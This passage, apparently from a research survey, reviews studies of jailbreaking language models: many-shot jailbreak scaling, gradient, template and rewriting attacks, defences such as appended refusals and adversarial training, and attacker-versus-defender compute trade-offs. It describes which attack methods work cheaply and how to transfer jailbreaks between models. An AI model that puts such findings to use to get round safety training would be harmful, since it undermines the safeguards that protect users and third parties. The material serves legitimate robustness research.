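The result comes from a single family of models, and Anil and colleagues label their sizes only from "tiny" to "huge", so outside readers can't work out how much α rises when a model doubles in size. They also say only that larger models are better in-context learners on "many tasks". In an older Anthropic family with up to 52 billion parameters, one value of α fitted every size on two harmless tests, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics, and size changed only the height of the curve. One value did not fit every size on the psychopathy questions, so the effect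 of size on learning speed seems to depend on what the model is learning.

Differences in training can also outweigh size. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked four models with 32 to 256 examples and used the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 to judge the results. The success rate peaked at 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B but reached only 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model from another developer. These two models differ in much more than size, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about the Claude family.

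### Why safety training mostly raises C

Anil and colleagues also measured how the power law changed during safety training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies, and reinforcement learning both raised C, but neither lowered α. The trained model was less likely to give a harmful reply with few examples in the prompt, but each further example helped the attacker as much as before training.

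They then trained models on the attack itself. In one experiment they fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to attacks with up to 10 examples, and tested it on attacks with up to 30. In another they used reinforcement learning on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family. C rose again and α hardly changed.

One explanation is that safety training changes a model's initial expectation of how the assistant in a conversation will behave, but not how the model updates that expectation. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) describes this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The model starts with some odds that the assistant complies with harmful requests, and each example of compliance multiplies those odds.

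Suppose the odds that a model complies with a harmful request start at 1 to 1,000, and each example in the prompt doubles them. After 10 examples, the odds are about even. If safety training lowers the starting odds to 1 to 1,000,000, the attacker needs 20 examples instead. For a model that learns faster, so that each example quadruples the odds, the attacker needs only 5 examples before the training and 10 after it. The same thousandfold reduction in starting odds therefore adds ten examples to the attack on the slower learner but only five to the attack on the faster one.

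Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Instruction tuning lowered the estimated starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought it back. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may use too little compute on instruction tuning, compared with pretraining, to change more than the starting probability.

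Their experiments on toy models suggest another disadvantage of size. They trained networks of up to 114 million parameters on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on only one. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before their starting assumption shifted to that source. If the same is true of real language models, a fixed amount of safety training would raise C less in a larger model.

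The Bayesian account is far from proven. On real models, the Bayesian law generally fitted about as well as rival formulas, including the power law, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models follow Bayes' theorem. The type of training also matters. When they trained the toy networks on pairs of preferred and rejected text instead, this changed both how the networks modelled the individual sources and their starting assumptions.

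Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B a harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples and recorded the models' activations. As the number of examples grew, the activations moved gradually from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. This suggests that the examples weaken the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal.

Chen and colleagues argue that the examples act like temporary fine-tuning on harmful data. Their derivation relies on an approximation that holds for small changes, and it averages the effects of the examples instead of adding them up. An average doesn't necessarily grow with more examples, so the formula doesn't by itself explain why longer attacks work better.

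### What the same training gain is worth

The power law explains why increasing C gives less protection to a model that learns quickly. This example uses invented figures and sets K to zero.

For an attacker to have a 50% chance of getting a harmful reply, the reply's negative log-probability must fall to about 0.7. This takes n = (C/0.7)^(1/α) examples. If C is 7, the attacker needs 10², or 100, examples for a model with α = 0.5, but only 10^1.25, or about 18, for one with α = 0.8.

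Now suppose safety training doubles C to 14 in both models. This multiplies the number of examples the attacker needs by 2^(1/α), which is 4 for the slow learner and about 2.4 for the fast one. The attacker then needs 400 examples against the slow learner but about 42 against the fast one.

In both models, the chance of a harmful reply after a single example has fallen from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 1.2 million. A developer who tested only short prompts would see a thousandfold improvement, but an attacker could cancel it by making the prompt 2.4 or 4 times as long, depending on the model.

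This comparison assumes that training doubles C in both models, which nobody has shown. Ganguli and colleagues found that RLHF made larger models harder to attack by one of their measures, so a larger model might gain more from training. In this example, training would have to triple the fast learner's C to make the attacker use four times as many examples.

### Is it the examples or the length of the prompt?

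Every extra example also makes the prompt longer, and models often perform worse on long inputs. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) point out that the attack might succeed because of the number of bad examples or because models with long context windows are easier to attack. If length is the cause, the main problem would be how models handle long inputs, and slower in-context learning would not solve it.

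Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples. They filled prompts of the same length with different numbers of examples, up to 2,048 in 128,000 tokens, and tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with GPT-4o as judge. Attack success depended more on prompt length than on the number of examples. It also rose, fell and rose again as prompts grew, whereas the power law predicts a steady rise.

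More surprisingly, harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and on the Llama models they worked better. A model might learn from harmless examples that the assistant in this conversation always answers, even though it can't learn from them that harmful requests deserve an answer. That would still be in-context learning, but of a broader pattern. Kim and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that the model develops a general tendency to respond whatever the content.

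However, the prompts in their main experiments opened with an instruction that was itself meant to get round safety training. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. Much of the measured effect may therefore come from an interaction between a long prompt and a different kind of jailbreak.

The content of the examples also appears to matter. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning and found that harmful examples made it more likely to comply, while it resisted harmless ones well, as in-context learning predicts. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Anil and colleagues found that the attack could succeed or fail with the same number of examples depending on how varied they were, which length alone can't explain.

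In-context learning probably explains much, but not all, of why larger models are more vulnerable. Kim and colleagues report that larger Llama models were more vulnerable than smaller ones even when the prompt contained only meaningless filler. Some of what looks like faster learning in larger Claude 2.0 models could be the same weakness.

### Warnings, retraining and a last-minute refusal

The simplest defence Anil and colleagues tested was text before and after the user's prompt, warning Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick and telling it that it could refuse. Against attacks with 205 examples, the warning cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. Putting 20 examples of refusals at the start of the prompt cut it only to 54%.

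According to the paper's main text, the 61% is for requests about deception, but an appendix describes a test on all four topics. The appendix is more likely to be right, since the undefended rates in the table above average 59% at 205 examples, while the rate for deception alone is 73%. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warning also made Claude refuse harmless requests, and left that trade-off to later work.

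Retraining can work better than the original study's experiments suggested. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, a mixture of ordinary chats and attacks that ended in a proper reply. Panickssery was also a co-author of the original study. They combined this with input sanitization, which removes the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so an attacker can only imitate them.

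Against their longest attacks, of 28 to 48 examples, the original model replied appropriately 3% to 79% of the time, depending on the dataset and the judge. The fine-tuned model did so at least 96% of the time. Fine-tuning also flattened the curve, often completely, which Anil and colleagues had not achieved.

Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded because their training data included attacks with imitation markers. The length of the training attacks may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on no more than 48, so their flat curve might not continue much further.

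On one dataset, the curve kept falling after fine-tuning, and they estimated that jailbreaks would start working again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that length would fit.

The fine-tuned model could still learn a new task from examples, which is encouraging given the fear that any fix would damage in-context learning. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before. In ordinary conversation, however, two AI judges comparing the two models' replies side by side more often preferred the original's. Input sanitization may also be less useful for larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because an 8-billion-parameter model couldn't make sense of the imitation markers, and a more capable model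 probably could.

Chen and colleagues propose a defence that needs no retraining. The developer adds one fixed example of a harmful request being refused after the user's prompt. With this defence, attacks using up to 256 examples succeeded about 4% of the time or less on all four models they tested, and the models' scores on ordinary tests hardly changed.

The attack's success depended heavily on where the refusal appeared in the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 58% of the time with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Position may also explain why the warning protected Claude 2.0 so much better than the 20 refusals did, since part of the warning came after the attack and all the refusals came before it. The Llama result is hard to reconcile with the view that harmful examples and refusals simply add up, because one refusal at the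 end outweighed hundreds of examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal has an unusually strong effect on a model that has already had safety training, but the effect of position suggests that putting the refusal last matters at least as much.

Their exact figures need some caution. The paper reports an undefended success rate of 39.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but attributes it to 32 examples in one place and 256 in another. The paper also tested existing attacks. An attacker who knew about the added refusal might find a way round it, as they might with a warning or a separate classifier that screens long prompts.

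These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026. They do suggest that many-shot jailbreaking had already become much less effective against leading commercial models. With 32 examples and no added defence, it succeeded on about 10% of HarmBench requests to each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack that adapts over several turns of conversation succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 36% of those to Gemini.

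## If attacker and defender both spend more compute, who gains?

Researchers mostly tested defences against many-shot jailbreaking on attacks of a fixed strength. But an attacker can spend more compute searching for a prompt that works, and a developer can spend more on training the model to resist. Howe and colleagues measured both kinds of spending in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (ICML 2025). When both sides doubled their compute, the attacker gained at every model size studied. The advantage was smaller against larger models, so defence might eventually win if models keep growing. These results come from text classifiers, and it is unclear whether they hold for chatbots.

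### Why they tested classifiers

Howe and colleagues tested ten models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters from Pythia, an open model family built for research. All ten have similar designs and were trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of size. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

To make a classifier, they replaced the last layer of a pretrained model, which normally picks the next token, with one that picks between two labels. They then fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks:

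- deciding whether an email is spam
- deciding whether a film review is positive
- picking the more helpful of two chatbot replies
- picking the more harmless of two chatbot replies
- checking whether two passwords match
- deciding which of two words is longer

A seventh task, for Qwen2.5's chat models only, was to refuse harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, with GPT-4o as judge.

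An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label was right before the attack and wrong after it, so the results don't depend on an unreliable judge. Classifiers also give a much wider range of model sizes to compare than chatbots would, because even very small models can do the task. The 7.6-million-parameter Pythia model labelled 98% of emails correctly, whereas the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model refused only 56% of harmful requests even without an attack.

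A wrong label is a different kind of failure from a harmful answer, so the results apply most directly to the classifiers that companies use to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. GCG finds the string by gradient-based search, BEAST builds it one token at a time without gradients, and a baseline tries random tokens. The string doesn't change the right answer. For example, a spam email with nonsense at the end is still spam.

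### Size alone helped on some tasks

Before any training against attacks, the effect of model size on robustness depended on the task. On film reviews, ten steps of GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, with two steps of GCG, size made no visible difference.

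The Qwen2.5 classifiers varied less, partly because their sizes span a narrower range. Howe and colleagues also suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset, much of it written by larger models, reduced the differences. Larger classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness.

Chance explains some of the unevenness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a post by Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) on an early version of the work, describes fine-tuning several copies of each Pythia model up to about 1 billion parameters, starting from slightly different points in the last 3% of pretraining. The copies differed widely in robustness, and these differences could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. Howe and colleagues suggest that training can settle on many solutions that work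 equally well on ordinary text, only some of which also withstand attacks.

On the refusal task, by contrast, robustness rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models already had safety training, and larger models learn more from each training example. This is plausible and matches Anthropic's early red-teaming study, where size helped only after RLHF. But the refusal task also differs from the others in its type of output and its use of an automatic judge. HarmBench, which tested chat models with safety training, found no link between size and robustness within families, so safety training doesn't guarantee that size will help.

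The method probably makes the benefit of size look smaller than it is, because the researchers attacked each model only on requests that it refused when asked plainly. The smallest model was therefore attacked on just over half of the requests, presumably the most blatant ones, while the largest was attacked on nearly all of them.

### More attack compute reliably buys more success

Attack compute is the computation an attacker spends on finding a successful attack. Its effect was much more regular than the effect of size. Howe and colleagues fitted straight lines to the log-odds of success against the logarithm of attack compute:

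log(p / (1 − p)) = a·log(compute) + b

Here p is the attack success rate, a is the slope and b sets the height of the line. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so p is roughly proportional to compute^a, which is a power law. If a were 0.5, an attacker would need four times as much compute to double a small success rate. When p is close to 1, the failure rate, 1 − p, is roughly proportional to compute^−a.

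Attacking a larger model always takes more compute, because every step of an attack runs the model. To test whether larger models were harder to attack beyond this, Howe and colleagues divided attack compute by each model's pretraining compute. Even by this measure, larger models usually took more compute to attack, and attack success rates often rose more slowly as the attacker used more compute. There were exceptions, such as the BEAST attack on the spam task, where extra compute helped the attacker more against larger models.

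### Adversarial training, step by step

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples so that it learns to withstand them. Howe and colleagues started with their fine-tuned classifiers and repeated this loop:

1. Attack 200 examples from the training data, searching for additions that fool the current version of the model.
2. Put the attacked examples, with their correct labels, into a growing pool.
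3. Draw 1,000 examples for the next round of training, mixing attacked ones from the pool with ordinary ones. After the first few rounds, 80% are attacked examples, mostly recent ones and ones the model finds hard.
4. Train the model on this mixture and save a copy for testing.

The ordinary examples keep the model from forgetting its original task. The attack has to get stronger during training, because the model soon learns to resist an attack of fixed strength, and the search then finds few new mistakes. The search ran for eight times as many steps in the last round as in the first.

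On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the success rate of the GCG attack from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But they needed more defence compute (the computation spent on training a model to resist attacks) because each round takes more computation. For example, a model ten times the size that needs half as many rounds would use about five times as much compute.

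How much a larger model helps the defender depends on whether attack examples or compute is scarcer. If people have to write the attacks by hand, a developer may run out of examples long before running out of compute, and a larger model makes better use of the examples available. If software generates the attacks, compute is more likely to be the limit.

### How far the resistance carries over

A developer can't train on every attack in advance, so robustness to one attack is of limited use unless it extends to others. Training against GCG also protected classifiers of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack, but larger models did not benefit more than smaller ones.

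When the attacker put the added tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model resisted reliably when the tokens came at the beginning, although Howe and colleagues ran that compute-intensive test only once per model. The content of the spam email and the type of attack were the same as in training. A model that had learned to ignore irrelevant text should have coped with the new position, so the models seem to have learned something narrower.

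Training on a weak attack gave less protection against a strong one, and the evidence on how model size affects this conflicts. In the 2024 post, Howe and colleagues reported that training on random tokens helped against GCG only in larger models, and suggested that those models had learned a more abstract idea of defence. In the final paper, small models benefited more, with GCG's success rate against them falling from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models benefited little. The experiments differed in several ways, including their attack budgets and number of training rounds, so neither result establishes how size affects transfer from weak attacks to strong ones.

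### The offence-defence plot

Howe and colleagues asked how much compute an attacker needs for GCG to succeed on 2% of inputs after a given amount of adversarial training. They plotted attack compute against defence compute on logarithmic axes, with a separate line for each model size.

A slope of 1 means that doubling defence compute doubles the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate, so the rate stays at 2% if both sides double their compute. The defender gains from a joint doubling if the slope is above 1, and the attacker gains if it is below 1. Every measured line had a slope below 1.

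For example, suppose the slope is 0.8 (an invented figure). The attack compute needed is then proportional to defence compute to the power of 0.8. If the developer doubles defence compute ten times, defence compute grows 2¹⁰ = 1,024-fold, but the attack compute needed grows only 2⁸ = 256-fold. An attacker who also doubled their compute ten times would now have four times the compute needed for a 2% success rate, and would succeed more than 2% of the time. To raise the attack compute needed 1,024-fold, the developer would have to increase defence compute about 5,800-fold.

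The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training. This case is more realistic because attackers rarely limit themselves to methods the developer has prepared for.

In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, an October 2024 talk on earlier results, Gleave (2024), one of the study's authors, said that a developer could double the compute attackers need by doubling the compute used for adversarial training. That would be a slope of 1, and the published slopes are worse for the defender. Gleave also pointed out that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack, and called the balance "very offense dominated".

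The plot compares the compute used to train a model once with the compute used to attack one input, so the slope doesn't show which side spends more in total. GCG searched for a new string for every input, so attacking a million emails would take a million searches, while the developer's single training run protects all of them. A large gap between the two amounts of compute may therefore matter less than it seems. It would matter much more if the attacker found a universal jailbreak, because the result of one search could then be reused for many requests.

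### Could larger models tip the balance?

The lines for larger models were further up and to the left on the plot, so the attacker needed more compute for a given amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues project that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. They argue that the shift between model sizes matters more in the long run than the slope of any one model's line.

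Defence gains from size, as the projection requires, only if larger models need fewer rounds of training or attackers need more steps to break them. If a model ten times the size takes the same number of rounds to train and the same number of steps to attack, both sides use about ten times as much compute and the balance between them is unchanged.

In the Pythia family, larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and attackers needed more steps to reach a given success rate against them even before that training. In Qwen2.5, attackers needed about the same number of steps at every model size before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used only 0.001% of pretraining compute, larger models were harder to attack in both families.

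In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tested part of the projection on the study's public data, using a preregistered method. For eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, Canale measured the defence compute needed to reduce the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack on spam to 10%. That compute grew as the 0.60 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times the size needed about four times as much. Pretraining compute grows tenfold for the same increase in size, so defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

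This supports the projection, because a 128-step attack takes roughly ten times as much compute on a model ten times the size, while the defence that holds its success rate to 10% takes only four times as much. The exponents for three other tasks were also well below 1, at 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word length, although the word-length estimate was too uncertain for Canale to draw a conclusion.

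The exponent may be too low, however, because Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, to keep total compute similar. They strengthened the attack gradually over each model's full set of rounds, so small models spent many rounds on weak attacks before they met strong ones. This probably inflated the estimate of the compute needed to defend them. Canale's estimate for the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, was 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to rule the problem out. The exponent may also rise with model size, though the evidence for this wasn't statistically significant. If it does, extending the trend to much larger models would underestimate the compute needed for defence.

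Other results from Howe and colleagues count against the projection. Larger models kept the lead they had at the start of adversarial training but did not extend it. If larger models improve only as fast as smaller ones, the defender's advantage has to come from that initial lead, which didn't exist on some tasks. The failure against tokens at the beginning of the text is more serious, because a developer could spend heavily on a large model and still leave it open to a simple variation of the attack.

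The attack used in training also has to be strong enough. Canale looked at models trained against random tokens, and none, at any size, got GCG's success rate down to 10%. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. It is unknown how much compute those models would need to reach 10%, and it might be that no amount is enough.

Even if every trend continues, the projection requires models to keep growing, because at any fixed size the slope stays below 1 and the attacker gains as both sides spend more. In the 2024 talk, Gleave also pointed out that larger models are more valuable to exploit, so attackers have reason to spend more on them. Gleave concluded at the time that the balance didn't change much with scale, a more pessimistic view than the final paper's.

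### What happened with image classifiers

Adversarial training has a longer history in image recognition, where the returns to scale have been poor. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The attacker may change every pixel slightly, and researchers measure how many of the attacked images a model still labels correctly. The best score rose from 44% to 71% over about six years, while models get close to 100% on unaltered images.

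Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 image classifiers that varied in size and training method. They took the best model at each level of training compute and fitted a power law to these models' accuracy under attack. The exponent was only 0.01, so a thousandfold increase in compute would raise accuracy from 60% to about 64%. Adding artificially generated training images gave a much better return.

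Their estimate is rough because they trained each model once, covered only a hundredfold range of compute, and couldn't reproduce the best published results. They got 59.9% with a recipe that had given 63.6% in an earlier paper. That gap is about as large as the gain the power law predicts from a thousandfold increase in compute, so details of the training method evidently matter a lot.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a more detailed law. For perfectly realistic training images, it takes this form:

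loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the loss measures how badly the model does on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and its dataset grow, leaving a loss of E.

The law showed that earlier researchers had used models that were too large and datasets that were too small. By correcting this, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record with a model less than a third of the size, and a larger training run reached 73.7% accuracy. But the law also predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

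Part of the limit comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best model got wrong, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Some of those clearly showed a different one. No classifier should be expected to give the original label for these 727 images. Most of the model's mistakes were still real failures. With the 727 images removed, its score rose to 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people.

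The image and text results aren't directly comparable. The image studies fix the attack's strength and measure how much extra training compute helps the defender, so they don't produce an offence-defence slope. Image attacks can also alter every pixel, whereas Howe and colleagues let the attacker add only a few tokens. This may be why the text classifiers could reach a failure rate below 5% while image classifiers still fail on a quarter of attacked images. Real jailbreaks can rewrite the whole request, which gives the attacker more freedom than adding a few tokens. The two image studies share an author and a dataset, so they aren't fully independent.

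*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in an image model's parameters cut the average failure rate by about 13 percentage points. But that average includes tests such as random noise and partly covered images, which are much easier to withstand than an attack that searches for a particular model's weaknesses.

### Evidence from newer language models

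Research from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of the classifier results but doesn't reproduce the offence-defence slope on chatbots. Canale looked for studies that directly measure how the effort needed to keep a model safe grows with its size, and found none for any type of risk.

Size alone was also an unreliable defense for reward models. Tamber and colleagues attacked reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that, as far as they knew, had never had adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted whole sentences worked better on larger models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models took much more compute to attack with gradient-based methods, but size had less effect on template attacks, which need little compute. Howe and colleagues relied mainly on a gradient-based attack, so their plot may overstate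 how much size protects against an attacker who can choose another method.

Adversarial training is now used on chatbots too, often with an attacker that also learns. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other. This improved the defender's safety by 17% more than training it against a fixed attacker. The result is consistent with the failure of random-token training, since in both cases the defender learned more from an attack that kept exposing new weaknesses.

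OpenAI has done the same on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as a web page. These aren't jailbreaks in the usual sense, because the user may have asked for nothing harmful, but attackers and defenders compete in a similar way.

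GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks in one especially hard set, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Wallace and colleagues also kept some types of task and some of the strongest attacks out of the training data. GPT-5.6 resisted between about half and 89% of attacks in these held-out tests, so its robustness transferred much better than the small classifiers' did when the attack moved to the beginning of the text. The models differ in other ways too, so adversarial training may not explain all of the improvement. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

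They did not train models of several sizes in this way, so their results can't show whether size shifts the balance. The results do show that how much an attacker gains from compute depends on how the compute is used. With the same number of queries to the target model, an attacker that learned from each reply succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. A slope measured with one attack can therefore become outdated when someone invents a better attack.

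Better defences could shift the advantage towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might gain more from extra compute if they trained models against attacks on their internal activations, which take less compute than searching for adversarial text. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) further reduces the compute this approach needs, but it too tests only classifiers and leaves chatbots to later work.

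## How much more does it cost to jailbreak a larger model?

Howe and colleagues measured the compute used by both attackers and defenders on text classifiers. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to jailbreak chatbots of different sizes. In the Qwen2.5 family, a gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much compute against a model with about 15 times as many parameters, so most of the increase came from running a bigger model. Attacks using ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much.

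### Work factor

Computer security experts have long rated systems by their work factor, the computation an attacker needs to break them. An attacker could find any encryption key by trying every possibility, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for anyone to try. A work factor estimate assumes that the attacker knows how the system is designed.

A success rate at a fixed number of attempts doesn't show how much effort a jailbreak took. It leaves out how many of the attempts were needed, and it counts every attempt equally even though they use different amounts of compute. One step of a gradient search runs the target model more than a hundred times, while a template attack runs it once. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should aim to make jailbreaks too expensive to be worthwhile, rather than impossible.

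### Counting the compute

A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion operations to write a 250-token reply, at two operations per parameter per token. Each attempt also runs the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks the reply. A rewriting attack adds a run of the model that rewrites the request, and a gradient search adds its extra runs of the target model.

Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts on each of 200 HarmBench requests, stopping early if the judge labeled a reply unsafe, and repeated the experiment ten times. For each number of attempts, they calculated the share of requests jailbroken so far and the average compute used per request. They plotted this share against compute and called the result a risk-compute curve.

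They summarise the curve by the compute at which the success rate first reaches 50%. This is an average over all requests, including those where the attack failed, so each successful jailbreak can take up to twice as much compute. The table gives this figure in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

| Qwen2.5 model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
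|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

Model size barely changed the template attack's success rate. The compute the attack needed did rise with size, but much less than for gradient search. On a second benchmark of 100 requests, compute rose 19.8-fold for gradient search and 2.7-fold for the template attack. These results agree well with those from the first benchmark, though the two tests aren't fully independent because some of the 100 requests come from HarmBench.

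### Are attempts more expensive, or are more of them needed?

The compute an attack takes is the compute per attempt times the number of attempts. Only the number of attempts reflects the model's resistance, because a model with no safety training would also take 15 times as much compute to run if it were 15 times as large. If the compute per attempt grew in proportion to the target's size, the gradient search would have needed only 20/15, or about 1.3, times as many steps against the largest model.

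That calculation is too simple, because the judge and the 7-billion-parameter model that does the rewriting each use the same amount of compute whichever model is attacked. The compute per attempt therefore grows less than 15-fold, and the number of attempts must grow by a factor of more than 1.3. The error is largest for rewriting attacks, which use both the judge and the rewriting model, but it is also large for template attacks. A reply from the smallest target takes only about 0.25 trillion operations, and the judge accounts for nearly all the rest of a template attack's compute.

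The published figures don't allow an exact separation. Ehghaghi and colleagues say the judge's input is about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens long, so each check would take about 32 trillion operations. But their total for templates on the smallest model is only 8.2 trillion. They also cut each request to 1,000 characters and each reply to 1,500 before judging, so the lengths may be in characters, and a check would then take about 8 trillion operations. On that assumption, from the smallest model to the largest, the compute per attempt rises about 10-fold for gradient search and 1.4-fold for templates, and the number of attempts about doubles with either attack.

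This is a reconstruction, but if it is roughly right, the contrast between 20-fold and 2.8-fold mostly reflects how much of each attack's compute is spent on the target. After ten attempts, gradient search failed on 27% of requests to the largest model and templates failed on only 6%, which still suggests a real difference between the attacks. However, ten steps is a very short gradient search, and the attacks that Canale analysed ran for 128.

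None of these attacks took much computing. Gradient search took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor for 200 requests, or at most about three minutes each. The other two attacks took an hour or less for all 200. A 20-fold increase from a few seconds of computing matters little to an attacker.

### Ways to avoid the cost

An attacker can also search for a jailbreak on a small model and use it on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran a gradient search on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and sent the resulting prompts to Qwen3-8B. These worked on 15% of the HarmBench requests and 6% of those in the second benchmark. This shortcut takes little compute, but more searching on the small model soon stopped helping. Qwen3-8B might also have answered some of the successful requests without a jailbreak.

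Copying a jailbreak that someone else has found takes even less computation. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which used a similar count of operations, acknowledges that using a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero operations. It argues that such lists are of limited value because developers soon patch the jailbreaks on them. That argument is weaker for models people have already downloaded, which the developer can't patch. Counting operations also leaves out the human work of inventing a template, so testers of frontier models often count hours of expert effort instead.

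Attackers can choose the easiest method, and the easiest methods are those for which model size increased the effort least. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four kinds of attack by the compute they used, across several model families and sizes. Attacks that reword the prompt generally achieved more for the same compute than attacks that search for a prompt by optimisation.

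The compute needed to jailbreak a model also depends on what the attacker asks for. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that, on one model with 4 billion parameters, the compute needed to reach 50% success with templates varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment requests needing the most and cybercrime requests the least. This variation was larger than the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

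### Later training stages made attacks cheaper

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, after each stage of its training. Their results are the clearest evidence that something other than size determines how much compute a jailbreak takes. Running the model takes nearly the same compute at every stage, so differences in the total mainly reflect the number of attempts. The figures are again trillions of operations to reach 50% success.

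| Latest training stage | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Example conversations | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Preferences between replies | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Rewards on checkable tasks | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

The supervised stage, which trains the model on example conversations, made the template attack 5.7 times as expensive. The two later stages then halved that cost. "Not reached" means only that ten attempts weren't enough, after which gradient search had succeeded on 31% of requests and rewriting on 42%.

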